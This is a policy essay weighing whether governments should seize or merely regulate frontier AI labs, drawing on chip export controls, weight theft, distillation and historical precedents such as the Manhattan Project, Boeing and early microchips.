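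A panel of cryptographers found in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the two American standards built on lattices, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve, but still advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. On 3 December, the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

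That same week, US officials urged a faster switch away from current cryptography because of other discoveries, still unpublished, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The British cyber agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's work, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

Banks and online shops need encryption that rivals can't break, and so do diplomats and armed forces. An intelligence service that found a serious flaw might keep it secret and read other countries' messages, while a company that sells AI to banks has good reason to publish it so that people can fix their systems. In this case a private company made the discovery and chose to publish. The attack broke no standard and would need a quantum computer to run, so it gave nobody a decisive advantage. But the same kind of system could produce a stronger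 result, and the company's managers might then be the first to decide what to do with it.

### Control before there is a product

When AI makes a country powerful by spreading through its economy, a government can watch thousands of firms adopt it and change the rules along the way. But automated research could give a few companies the decisive asset before they had sold anything. According to CSET's report, developers often use new models for their own research before releasing them. A lab could therefore get far ahead without a new product or a sudden increase in revenue, and rules that apply only when a company releases a model would come too late.

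A government would also find it hard to see what was happening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redacted information could help other developers speed up. That is a sensible commercial reason for secrecy, and a government worried about foreign rivals might also want to keep the information secret, but the government would need to see it first.

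Some people in the industry want the state involved. In its September report, OpenAI proposes that the law require companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should read METR's full report.

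None of this requires the government to own a lab. METR reached its conclusions with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, but only because Anthropic gave it access. A law could give government inspectors similar access whether or not a company agreed, and could require companies to report discoveries, such as a way to break encryption, before publishing or using them. Inspectors could also check how well a lab protects its models from theft.

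The case for stronger government control comes from disagreements over what the automated researchers should work on. A company might want all of them working on its next model when the government wants them working on missile defence. The government could pay for their time, or run a licensed copy of the model on its own chips with its own secret data, and compel the company to provide service only in emergencies. Owning the company's shares would add little to this except a claim on the profits.

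If a government seized a lab today and the staff left, the lab would lose much of its value, because people still set research priorities and step in when the AI gets stuck on many of the longer tasks. Full automation would remove that obstacle, since the AI systems doing the research would keep working without the staff. A government might therefore find a lab easiest to seize just when its research had become most powerful.

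## Whether an AI lead can be kept from rivals

A government that controlled the best automated researchers would gain little if its rivals had equally good ones a few months later. How long it could stay ahead depends on how excludable its advantage is, meaning how well it can keep others from having it too. A film at a cinema is excludable because the cinema can turn away people without tickets, but a town's fireworks are not, because anyone nearby can watch them.

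Economists also ask whether a good is rival in use, meaning that one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Unlike a sandwich, a recipe isn't rival, since a cook can give it to a thousand people and still make the dish.

AI includes both kinds of good. A chip that is busy with one company's model can't run another's, but many companies can use the same weights and training methods at once. If a spy copies a lab's weights, the lab can go on using them and may not notice the theft. Its country is as productive as before and has lost only its lead. Losing the lead matters a great deal to a country that wants to win a war or outgrow everyone else, and much less to one that just wants to be rich.

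### Chips and data centres

Chips are the easiest part of AI to keep from a rival, because they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers can still smuggle them, rent them abroad, buy weaker American chips when Washington allows it, or use Chinese ones.

Nobody knows how much smuggling there is. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers, diverted Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of one of China's largest AI data centres at $6.4 billion, so a single smuggling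 network could matter.

A Chinese company can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet without any chip crossing the border. Critics in Congress complained that controls on physical exports didn't cover this, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close the gap. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), overseas data centres that serve companies from countries such as China and Russia now have to identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing requirements. Johnson adds that data centres and exporters must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

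China's own chips are a long way behind. Huawei, its biggest AI chip developer, has a large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates how much power the buildings could use by counting the cooling units in satellite pictures, and uses Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips are probably inside. It estimates that the site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

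One possible exception is a one-gigawatt data centre that the Chinese developer Z.ai has reportedly built using only Chinese chips (James, 2026, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*). If all its power went to chips as efficient as Horinger's, the site would have about two-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity. But as of July, Z.ai had switched on only part of the site.

China has plenty of electricity, so its main problem is making enough good chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is particularly short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make for it in 2028, Huawei's output that year would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

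American chip sales to China could close the gap faster than smuggling could. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's older H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic per second as an H100, so three million of them would equal around 37 Horingers.

### Weights

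Model weights are much easier to steal. A trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. A lab can limit which employees have access, encrypt the files and cap how fast data can leave its network, but these measures also hinder its own researchers. It is hard to know how well they work, because a successful theft might never become public.

Many developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough chips can then run the model, and the developer can't take it back. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Their lag behind closed models, whose weights stay secret, gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts even without theft.

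Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier depend on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored about 152 on Epoch's index of capabilities, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

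Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The institute's estimate was six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV. In October, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months.

So a thief who copied the weights of a released American model would save between a few months and eight months. An unreleased model would be more valuable, because American labs have stronger models than the ones they sell. Published comparisons leave those models out, though Chinese labs may be holding models back too.

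A country that stole a model would also need chips to run it. With a fourteenth of its rival's chips, it could run only about a fourteenth as many copies. That would be a severe handicap in automating millions of jobs, but might be no handicap in finding flaws in an air-defence network. Stealing weights can therefore wipe out a military lead while leaving much of an economic one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the economic half of this argument. It predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, but expected America's larger stock of chips to remain a major advantage in transforming its economy.

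### Training methods

Methods are harder still to protect because engineers can remember them. Methods spread through published papers, job changes and sometimes theft. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

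Even an announcement can reveal a method. When OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it did more computing per question. Tom Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a few months later.

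Labs can stop publishing, divide projects so that few people know everything, and restrict where departing staff may work. But developers with far fewer chips have kept up surprisingly well. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with GPT-5's 150. The estimate of GPT-5's computing power is speculative, but the difference is large enough that Moonshot must have had very good methods or help from another developer's model.

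### Access to a running model

A lab that guards its weights and methods still sells access to its model, and customers can use the answers to train another one, a method called distillation. A developer sends a strong "teacher" model thousands or millions of questions, throws out the bad answers and trains a "student" on the rest. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and put together 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from Alibaba. Reuters described this case, among others, in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation suits a company that is short of chips, because the company pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it.

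According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese labs had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which might not look unusual for a busy programmer.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory. They accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to ExecutiveGov, the agencies think distillation narrowed the gap with American models and cut the companies' research and computing costs. CyberScoop quotes them as calling it "the core" of the companies' development strategy. The companies allegedly used many routes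 to get around restrictions, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). It called the accusations groundless, said AI companies everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private talks in Chengdu in July, when they told the Americans they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

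The ministry is right that distillation is common and legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one reason, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which is right.

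Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student model still needs computing power. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said China can "never get ahead" this way. But a follower may be able to deny the leader a decisive advantage just by staying a few months behind.

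Labs can check customers' identities, block suspicious accounts and show less of a model's reasoning. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, expects better detection to make distilled capabilities hard to sustain. But complete protection would require labs not to sell access at all, which would also cut off their income.

### Products built with AI

Finally, rivals can buy or imitate what people make with AI. A government can restrict exports of an AI-designed robot, but if companies sell it widely, somebody will take one apart to copy it. Software and business practices spread even more easily.

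Many products don't need the best model. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Developers who use OpenRouter probably care more about price than most companies do, so this doesn't mean Chinese models lead overall. But if a cheap model can handle most office work, keeping the best one secret won't stop rivals from automating their offices.

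### Whether copying can keep up

Davidson worries most about the objection that technology spreads to other countries. He thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. In the twentieth century, Japan and then China grew much faster than the United States by adopting technologies that already existed, and AGI wouldn't obviously stop other countries from doing the same.

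His main reason is that AGI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to, say, German manufacturers, and their systems would teach German workers to build better robots in German factories. The next generation of robots would then appear first in Germany. A US ban on such sales would greatly reduce the companies' revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

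Many Americans would also object to making themselves poorer to dominate other democracies. Davidson thinks such an effort would most likely come from an alliance that extended today's chip controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the United States might also attempt it.

One reply is that AI may soon improve faster than people can copy it. A rival that always needed six months to copy an advance would fall further behind as progress sped up, like the follower in Davidson's growth example.

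Going by the British figures on hacking, open-weight models may have fallen further behind in capability even as their lag in months got shorter. The lag fell from between six and ten months to between four and seven, but progress was also speeding up. At the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic's models, four to seven months contain as much progress as about eight to thirteen months did before. At METR's lower estimate of 1.4, for all developers together, the distance hardly changed. This calculation is rough, since METR's estimates cover much more than hacking.

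The reply depends on copying staying slow, and I doubt that it will. Rivals will have AI as well, and much of distillation is already automatic. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, some security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build working attacks, for about $1,000 per browser version. Copying a chip factory, by contrast, takes years of construction and experience. So I expect software to keep spreading quickly after AGI, unless the leader keeps it entirely secret, and a lead in chips and factories to last longer.

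### When seizure would pay

Seizing an AI lab to protect its lead makes sense only if the state would keep much more of the lead from rivals than the company does, and if that gain outweighs the damage the state does by taking over. Seizure would not help if the lead would leak just as fast under state control, or if private companies can already keep it from rivals.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that a lead is worth 100 to a country if no rival can copy any of it. With private companies in charge, the country retains 50 per cent of that value. A state project guards its secrets better and retains 70 per cent, but it is less efficient and loses a fifth of what it retains. That leaves 56, so seizure beats private ownership by 6. If export controls raise the private figure to 60 per cent, private ownership beats seizure by 4.

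The result depends on how inefficient the state project is. Without the export controls, the project could waste up to 29 per cent of the value before it did worse than the companies, but with them only 14 per cent.

A state project would benefit from export controls too. In the example, the controls cut private leakage by a fifth, from 50 to 40. If they also cut the state project's leakage by a fifth, the project would retain 76 per cent, worth 60.8 after the loss from inefficiency, and would still be very slightly ahead. The case against seizure therefore holds only if the 70 per cent already includes the controls. That seems a fair assumption, since a government willing to seize a lab would presumably restrict exports as well.

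The result can be very different for a military secret, because it may be worthless once the rival knows it. Suppose a company has a 20 per cent chance of keeping a software flaw secret until the government needs it, and the state has a 70 per cent chance. If the secret flaw is worth 100 and state control loses a fifth of that value to inefficiency, the expected value is 56 under the state and 20 under the company. Chip controls hardly affect this comparison, but it applies only to the flaw, not to the company's other work.

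| Channel | Can the leader exclude rivals? | Example | Control this favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | Yes, while it stays secret | A new way of tracking missile trucks | Government command of that capability, through a strict licence or a defence contract |
| Military | Hardly | Drones that run on open-weight models | Purchasing, with fast adoption by the armed forces |
| Economic | Mostly | Large numbers of advanced chips | Export limits, with the chips in private hands |
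| Economic | Hardly | AI for routine office work | Ordinary regulation and private diffusion |
| Both | Only with great effort | An unreleased model that speeds up AI research | Licensing with strict security rules, or seizure if the company can't or won't follow them |

Only the last of these cases gives a state much reason to seize a whole lab, and even then the state would have to show that strict rules weren't enough.

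### Excluding rivals without owning the lab

Chip controls are good evidence that a state often doesn't need to own a company to keep its technology from rivals. The United States has kept China far behind in computing power without owning Nvidia. It could likewise set security standards for model weights, classify certain methods, and require a licence before foreigners can use the most capable models. A state-owned lab that sold access to its model would be just as exposed to distillation as a private one. It would be safer only if it stopped selling access, which the government could also order a private lab to do.

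Rules can take a long time to make, however. A congressman introduced a bill on remote access to chips in 2025, but the Commerce Department did not issue its rule until November 2026. A government that owned the data centres could have turned the customers away at once. Sytsma recommends preparing measures in advance, because there may be less time to act than an ordinary policy cycle takes. That would help with leaks a government can foresee, but a government inside the lab would be more likely to notice the ones it had not foreseen.

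Yet some delays start within the government, and state ownership of Nvidia wouldn't have prevented the one over Megaspeed. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024, and Nvidia put it on its own "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026 Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have waited to avoid upsetting relations with China.

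Money is the most serious difficulty for a government that wants to control a lab without owning it. Frontier developers pay for their next model partly by selling the current one. If the government stopped a lab from selling its best model to anyone who might copy it, the lab would lose much of its income, and the government would probably have to make up the difference. The lab would then depend on the government for money and need its permission to sell to anyone else. That is close to the partnership Aschenbrenner predicted, even if private shareholders still owned the lab.

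## What states owned and what they bought: nuclear weapons, aircraft and computing

The United States has long relied on private companies that got most of their revenue from the government. In 1956 Boeing got 98 per cent of its business from the federal government, according to The Seattle Times, but it still belonged to its shareholders. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Aschenbrenner compares AGI with them, but also thinks the labs might end up working with the Defense Department much as Boeing does.

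### Nuclear weapons

Private companies did much of the Manhattan Project's industrial work. DuPont, a chemical company, built the plants that made plutonium. An offshoot of the engineering firm M. W. Kellogg designed K-25, a uranium enrichment plant run by Union Carbide. K-25 cost $512 million and was the world's largest factory under one roof. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History (2014), President Roosevelt had to call DuPont's president to persuade him. People had called DuPont a war profiteer after the First World War, so it insisted on a fee of one dollar and let the government have all the patents. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont later charged another dollar to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb.

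The government paid DuPont's costs and owned what the company built. Some smaller contractors used their own buildings and equipment, but the government still owned the radioactive material, according to a Department of Energy document.

After the war Congress turned this into a legal monopoly. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and dealt with each stage of production separately:

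- Ore. Private companies could mine uranium, but needed a licence to sell or move it once it was out of the ground.
- Bomb material. The Commission owned all plutonium and enriched uranium, including any that private researchers made, and had to compensate the previous owners.
- Plants. The Commission owned every plant that could make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run these plants under contract, and could own research facilities too small to matter.
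- Weapons. Nobody could make or own one without the Commission's permission.
- Knowledge. Congress cancelled patents on making bomb material and weapons, again with compensation. Anyone who passed on secret data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

Congress said in the Act that it couldn't yet tell how civilian uses of atomic energy would affect society. Before licensing any such use, the Commission had to report to Congress and then wait 90 days.

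In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and use nuclear fuel under licence, although the Atomic Energy Commission kept legal title to the fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. The state kept the weapons. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same path, with a government project first and private civilian uses later. But frontier AI developers already have customers throughout the economy, whereas nobody was selling nuclear electricity in 1946, so companies lost very little by waiting eight years for permission to own reactors.

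The nuclear case is also a weaker precedent for seizure than it looks, because the government had already paid for nearly all of the plants. The 1946 Act mostly moved them from the army to the new Commission, and there was no large private nuclear industry to take over. A government that wanted to own the AI labs would have to take them from the investors who paid for them.

### Aircraft

The state owned the first atomic bomb used in war from the enriched uranium onwards, but the B-29 that dropped it came from industry. Boeing designed the aircraft and the air force bought it. Situational Awareness points out that the B-29 cost more to develop than the bomb. Expense therefore doesn't explain why the state took over bomb production.

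Aircraft companies still got a great deal of public help. During the Second World War the federal Defense Plant Corporation built aircraft factories, kept ownership of them and leased them to manufacturers. A decade later Boeing still leased much of its space from the government and owned only 30 per cent of its floor space (Vella, 1957, *The selling of the 707*). Leasing made defence work very profitable for shareholders. Boeing's profit in 1956 was only 3.2 per cent of its sales, but 21.6 per cent of its invested capital. The air force also wasn't tied to one supplier, since Douglas Aircraft built about 275 B-47 bombers from Boeing's designs.

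Civilian jets were a much bigger risk for Boeing. The company and other manufacturers wanted the government to pay for a prototype jet airliner, but Congress did not pass the bill. So Boeing spent $16 million of its own profits on one, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, although it had earned less than $1.4 million a year on average from 1946 to 1949. Boeing based the prototype partly on its bombers and developed both a military tanker and the 707 airliner from it. By 1960 more than half of Boeing's revenue came from airlines. Time's *Boeing captures the cruise missile contract and dominates world aviation* reported that only 17 per cent came from government contracts in 1979.

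The same company did both military and civilian work. The government restricts who can buy Boeing's bombers but lets the company sell airliners, and it has never needed to own Boeing to enforce that distinction.

### Computers and microchips

Computing depended on the government even more heavily at the start. The army paid for ENIAC, America's first electronic digital computer, and the government provided about three-quarters of the field's funding in the 1950s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in that decade and still covered about 35 per cent in 1963.

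The largest project was SAGE, an air defence system that collected data from radars and other sources so that its operators could track Soviet bombers. It had 23 centres, each with two IBM computers, one running and one on standby. The system cost between $8 billion and $12 billion. It was out of date by the time it was finished in 1963, because the United States had become more worried about missiles than bombers. But IBM had earned over $500 million from it, and built an airline reservation system using what it had learned.

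The government made little effort to keep this knowledge to itself. MIT developed a new kind of computer memory with navy and air force money, then licensed it to IBM and many of IBM's competitors. The non-profit company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had left for other businesses. Its policy was not to match higher salary offers, because it thought part of its job was to train programmers for the country. Aschenbrenner's Project would instead monitor researchers constantly and limit their freedom to leave.

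Microchips show how much a government can achieve just by buying things. In the 1950s the army, navy and air force each paid for a different way of making electronics smaller, but none of these led to the microchip. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first one in 1958 without government money, though he knew the military was interested. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper, chips went into large-scale production because NASA chose them for the Apollo guidance computer and the air force chose them for the Minuteman II missile. IBM, the largest private customer for semiconductors, had decided not to use them in its new computers.

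The Apollo computers used about 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers*. Such orders encouraged companies to spend their own money. Robert Noyce of the chipmaker Fairchild estimated in *Integrated circuits in military equipment* that an initial $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development.

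Commercial demand then grew much faster than military demand. The government bought all $4 million worth of chips sold in 1962. In 1968 it bought $115 million worth, but other customers bought nearly $200 million worth. Commercial demand also outgrew military demand at Boeing and in the wider semiconductor market.

| What was sold | Government share early on | Government share later |
|---|---|---|
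| Boeing's products | 98% in 1956 | 17% in 1979 |
| All American semiconductors | 48% in 1960 | 12% in 1977 |
| American integrated circuits | 100% in 1962 | 37% in 1968 |

The armed forces wanted chips that could survive radiation and extreme temperatures, and that they could keep buying for as long as a weapon was in service. By the 1970s most chip companies had customers they preferred, and the chips in American weapons were falling behind those sold in shops. In 1979 the Defense Department began a programme to develop very fast military chips. Its cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion.

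The chips met their first technical targets, but the department restricted commercial use of the technology so that the Soviet Union couldn't copy it. Intel refused to take part and by 1988 was about to release a chip with more than a million transistors. At that point only one weapon system, the F-111D aircraft, was receiving the programme's chips, partly because managers of other weapons didn't want to risk using new technology.

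A government that leaves a technology in private hands can therefore lose its influence over the companies. A developer with many civilian customers can turn down military work, as Intel did then and as Anthropic did in 2026 when it refused some military uses of its models. But the restricted programme gives little reason to prefer government control, because it spent a lot of money on good chips that weapons makers were slow to use, while private companies built similar ones for everyone else.

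### Who owned each stage

| Stage | Nuclear weapons, 1946 to 1954 | Military aircraft | Computers and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key materials | State owned all plutonium and enriched uranium | Private | Private |
| Factories | State | Some state-owned and leased to companies | Mostly private |
| Running the factories | Companies under contract | Companies | Companies |
| Designs | State secrets, with no private patents | Companies, with military designs kept secret | Companies and universities, often licensed widely |
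| Finished military product | State | State, by purchase | State, by purchase |
| Civilian product | Hardly any, and only under licence | Private | Private |

Private companies ran the factories in all three industries, which weakens a common argument against nationalizing AI. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that the economist Tyler Cowen contrasts the Manhattan Project's top-down control with AI, where private companies built the strongest models, even in China. But the Manhattan Project needed private companies too. A government could own an AI lab and pay its current managers to run it, much as Union Carbide ran K-25. The researchers might not stay, however, because nobody is likely to accept a one-dollar fee outside a world war.

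### Tabarrok's reply to Aschenbrenner

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but argues that this does not make a government project inevitable. Tanks and missiles depend on steel, explosives, computers and electricity, yet the American government only buys most of these, and often isn't the largest customer.

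Tabarrok uses the B-2 stealth bomber as an example. Building a B-2 requires jet engines, but having them isn't enough to know how to build one. The government can therefore leave the early steps of production open and keep only the last few secret. That protects the weapon at much lower cost than taking over the jet engine industry. Aschenbrenner says that AGI secrets will deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber or the Columbia-class submarine. Tabarrok replies that much of the supply chain for those weapons is private and open.

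For Tabarrok, the question is whether AGI will be a finished weapon or an input. He agrees that governments will fight to keep everyone else out if it is a single all-powerful system that can do any task on command. But he thinks it is more likely to resemble electricity, which is useful only in combination with other things. A military could then buy the same AI as everyone else and add its own secret data and tools. He supports this with evidence from Aschenbrenner. GPT-4 by itself could solve only about 2 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real software tasks. It could solve 14 to 23 per cent with scaffolding from a product called Devin, meaning software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The company behind Devin had a valuable product without owning the model inside it, and Tabarrok thinks a military could also build on a model it doesn't own.

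His history is slightly oversimplified. The government was much more than a customer when it paid for three-quarters of computing and owned many of the factories where companies built its bombers. It also bought every chip made in 1962. But he is right about ownership, since none of this led the government to take over Boeing, IBM or Texas Instruments.

### Does the test work for AGI?

The evidence about scaffolding is out of date. Models now work as agents for hours with little added equipment, and AGI could presumably write any scaffolding it needed. The need for scaffolding looked like a weak barrier even in 2024. In a LessWrong comment on Tabarrok's *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reader who had worked at an AI start-up said that a few engineers at the company had built fairly effective scaffolding in a few months. For hacking, turning a model into a usable tool may already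 take very little work. Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox needed only an open-weight model and some published security fixes, and no military secrets.

Stolen weights are a bigger problem for Tabarrok's argument. Keeping the last steps secret stops a rival from copying an American weapon, but not from making its own with the same input. This hardly mattered with jet engines or electricity, because America's main rivals could already make their own. But if a rival can't yet build a comparable model, stealing the weights gives it the most difficult part. The LessWrong commenter concludes that protecting the weights would become vital and would draw the government in. That is a good argument for strict security, but, as with chips, a government can impose security rules on a company it doesn't own.

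But many military uses still need things that AI companies don't have. TBPN Digest reports that by March 2026 American intelligence officials were using Anthropic's Claude to interpret data they had collected and to help plan operations, even while Anthropic and the Defense Department were arguing over whether to ban it from government work. This is very close to what Tabarrok predicted, with the company supplying a general model and the state supplying the secret data and the forces that would act on the results.

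Tabarrok's argument would be stronger if it relied on data and hardware instead of scaffolding. A very capable AI can write software for itself, but it would still need the navy's sonar recordings to find submarines and real interceptors to shoot down missiles. The armed forces also have to trust a system enough to connect it to their weapons, and the military chip programme shows how long that can take even after the government has paid for the technology.

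The test's result therefore depends on the capability. A model that can break into military networks by itself is close to a finished weapon, but the same model is only an input to tracking submarines or running a missile shield.

Tabarrok's test also leaves out Aschenbrenner's fear that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. Keeping military data secret would not prevent that, because the danger would come from the company that owned the model. No electricity company has ever had that kind of power. If AGI gave it to a lab, the state would have a strong reason to take command, even if the model needed much more work before it was useful to an army.

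### What set nuclear weapons apart

A lack of civilian uses didn't always lead to state ownership. Boeing had almost no civilian sales in 1956 and chips had none in 1962, but Boeing and the chipmakers stayed private. Having few civilian uses did make state ownership easier, because the government had no large commercial industry to disrupt. Once private nuclear power looked practical, Congress opened the industry to companies. AGI would have more civilian uses than almost any earlier technology, so state ownership would be very disruptive.

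State ownership of nuclear weapons production was practical because bombs need scarce material. Making enough plutonium or enriched uranium for a bomb took enormous plants, and Congress could write a law about a few substances that inspectors could find and weigh. Advanced AI chips are the closest equivalent, but the same chip can train a dangerous model or a harmless one. A lasting legal limit would also be hard to set. The 1946 Act drew its line at plants able to make a bomb's worth of material, an amount that doesn't change much from year to year. A limit based on computing power would have to fall quickly, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach the same AI performance.

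The government also didn't want nuclear bombs in private hands, because a single one can destroy a city. A bomber can't do much harm without a trained crew, an airfield and bombs, and a guidance chip is harmless by itself. AGI could fall anywhere in this range, depending on what it can do without people or equipment.

Nuclear weapons had all three features at once, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered most. But the Minuteman II missile shows how precisely a government can divide a weapon between public and private owners. The state owned the nuclear material in the warhead, while Boeing made the missile and Texas Instruments designed chips for its guidance system. Each part was a separate object that someone could lock up or sell. An AI model's dangerous and harmless abilities may depend on the same weights, in which case the government couldn't take the dangerous abilities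 and leave the harmless ones with the company.

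## Why an economic advantage may favour wide private adoption

A government that seized a lab for its AI's dangerous abilities would also become the supplier of AI to thousands of ordinary businesses. It might accept that role to get a decisive weapon. A government that wants AGI for economic growth has more to lose from seizing a lab, because a general-purpose technology makes a country richer mainly through the firms that use it. If state ownership made those firms slower to adopt AI, it would reduce the growth the government wanted.

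### Ding's theory of technological leadership

Jeffrey Ding, who studied electricity and armed forces with Allan Dafoe, sets out the economic theory behind this argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Ding thinks a technological revolution favours the country that gets a general-purpose technology into the most workplaces, even if another country invented it. Many earlier writers thought it favours the country that dominates a few new industries and earns monopoly profits from them until others catch up, but Ding thinks the larger gains come later and across the whole economy. According to a summary from the Elliott School at his university, Ding asks why some states were more successful than others at adopting new technologies on a large scale.

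His answer is mostly about skills. A country needs many competent engineers, and schools and professional bodies that turn the know-how of a few experts into standard methods. Ding and Dafoe describe this as widening a country's knowledge, as opposed to deepening it. Electrical engineering and computer science became separate disciplines only after the technologies had appeared, and these disciplines gave people of ordinary talent routines to follow.

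The book tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Ding attributes Britain's lead to the spread of iron machinery through many trades rather than to cotton, its most spectacular industry. Although France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, Britain had more mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. These mechanics trained through apprenticeships and later in mechanics' institutes.

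In the second industrial revolution, Germany dominated synthetic dyes and had the best chemists, yet the United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms used to make guns, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers, and engineers agreed on standards for things like screw threads, so methods that worked in one factory also worked in others.

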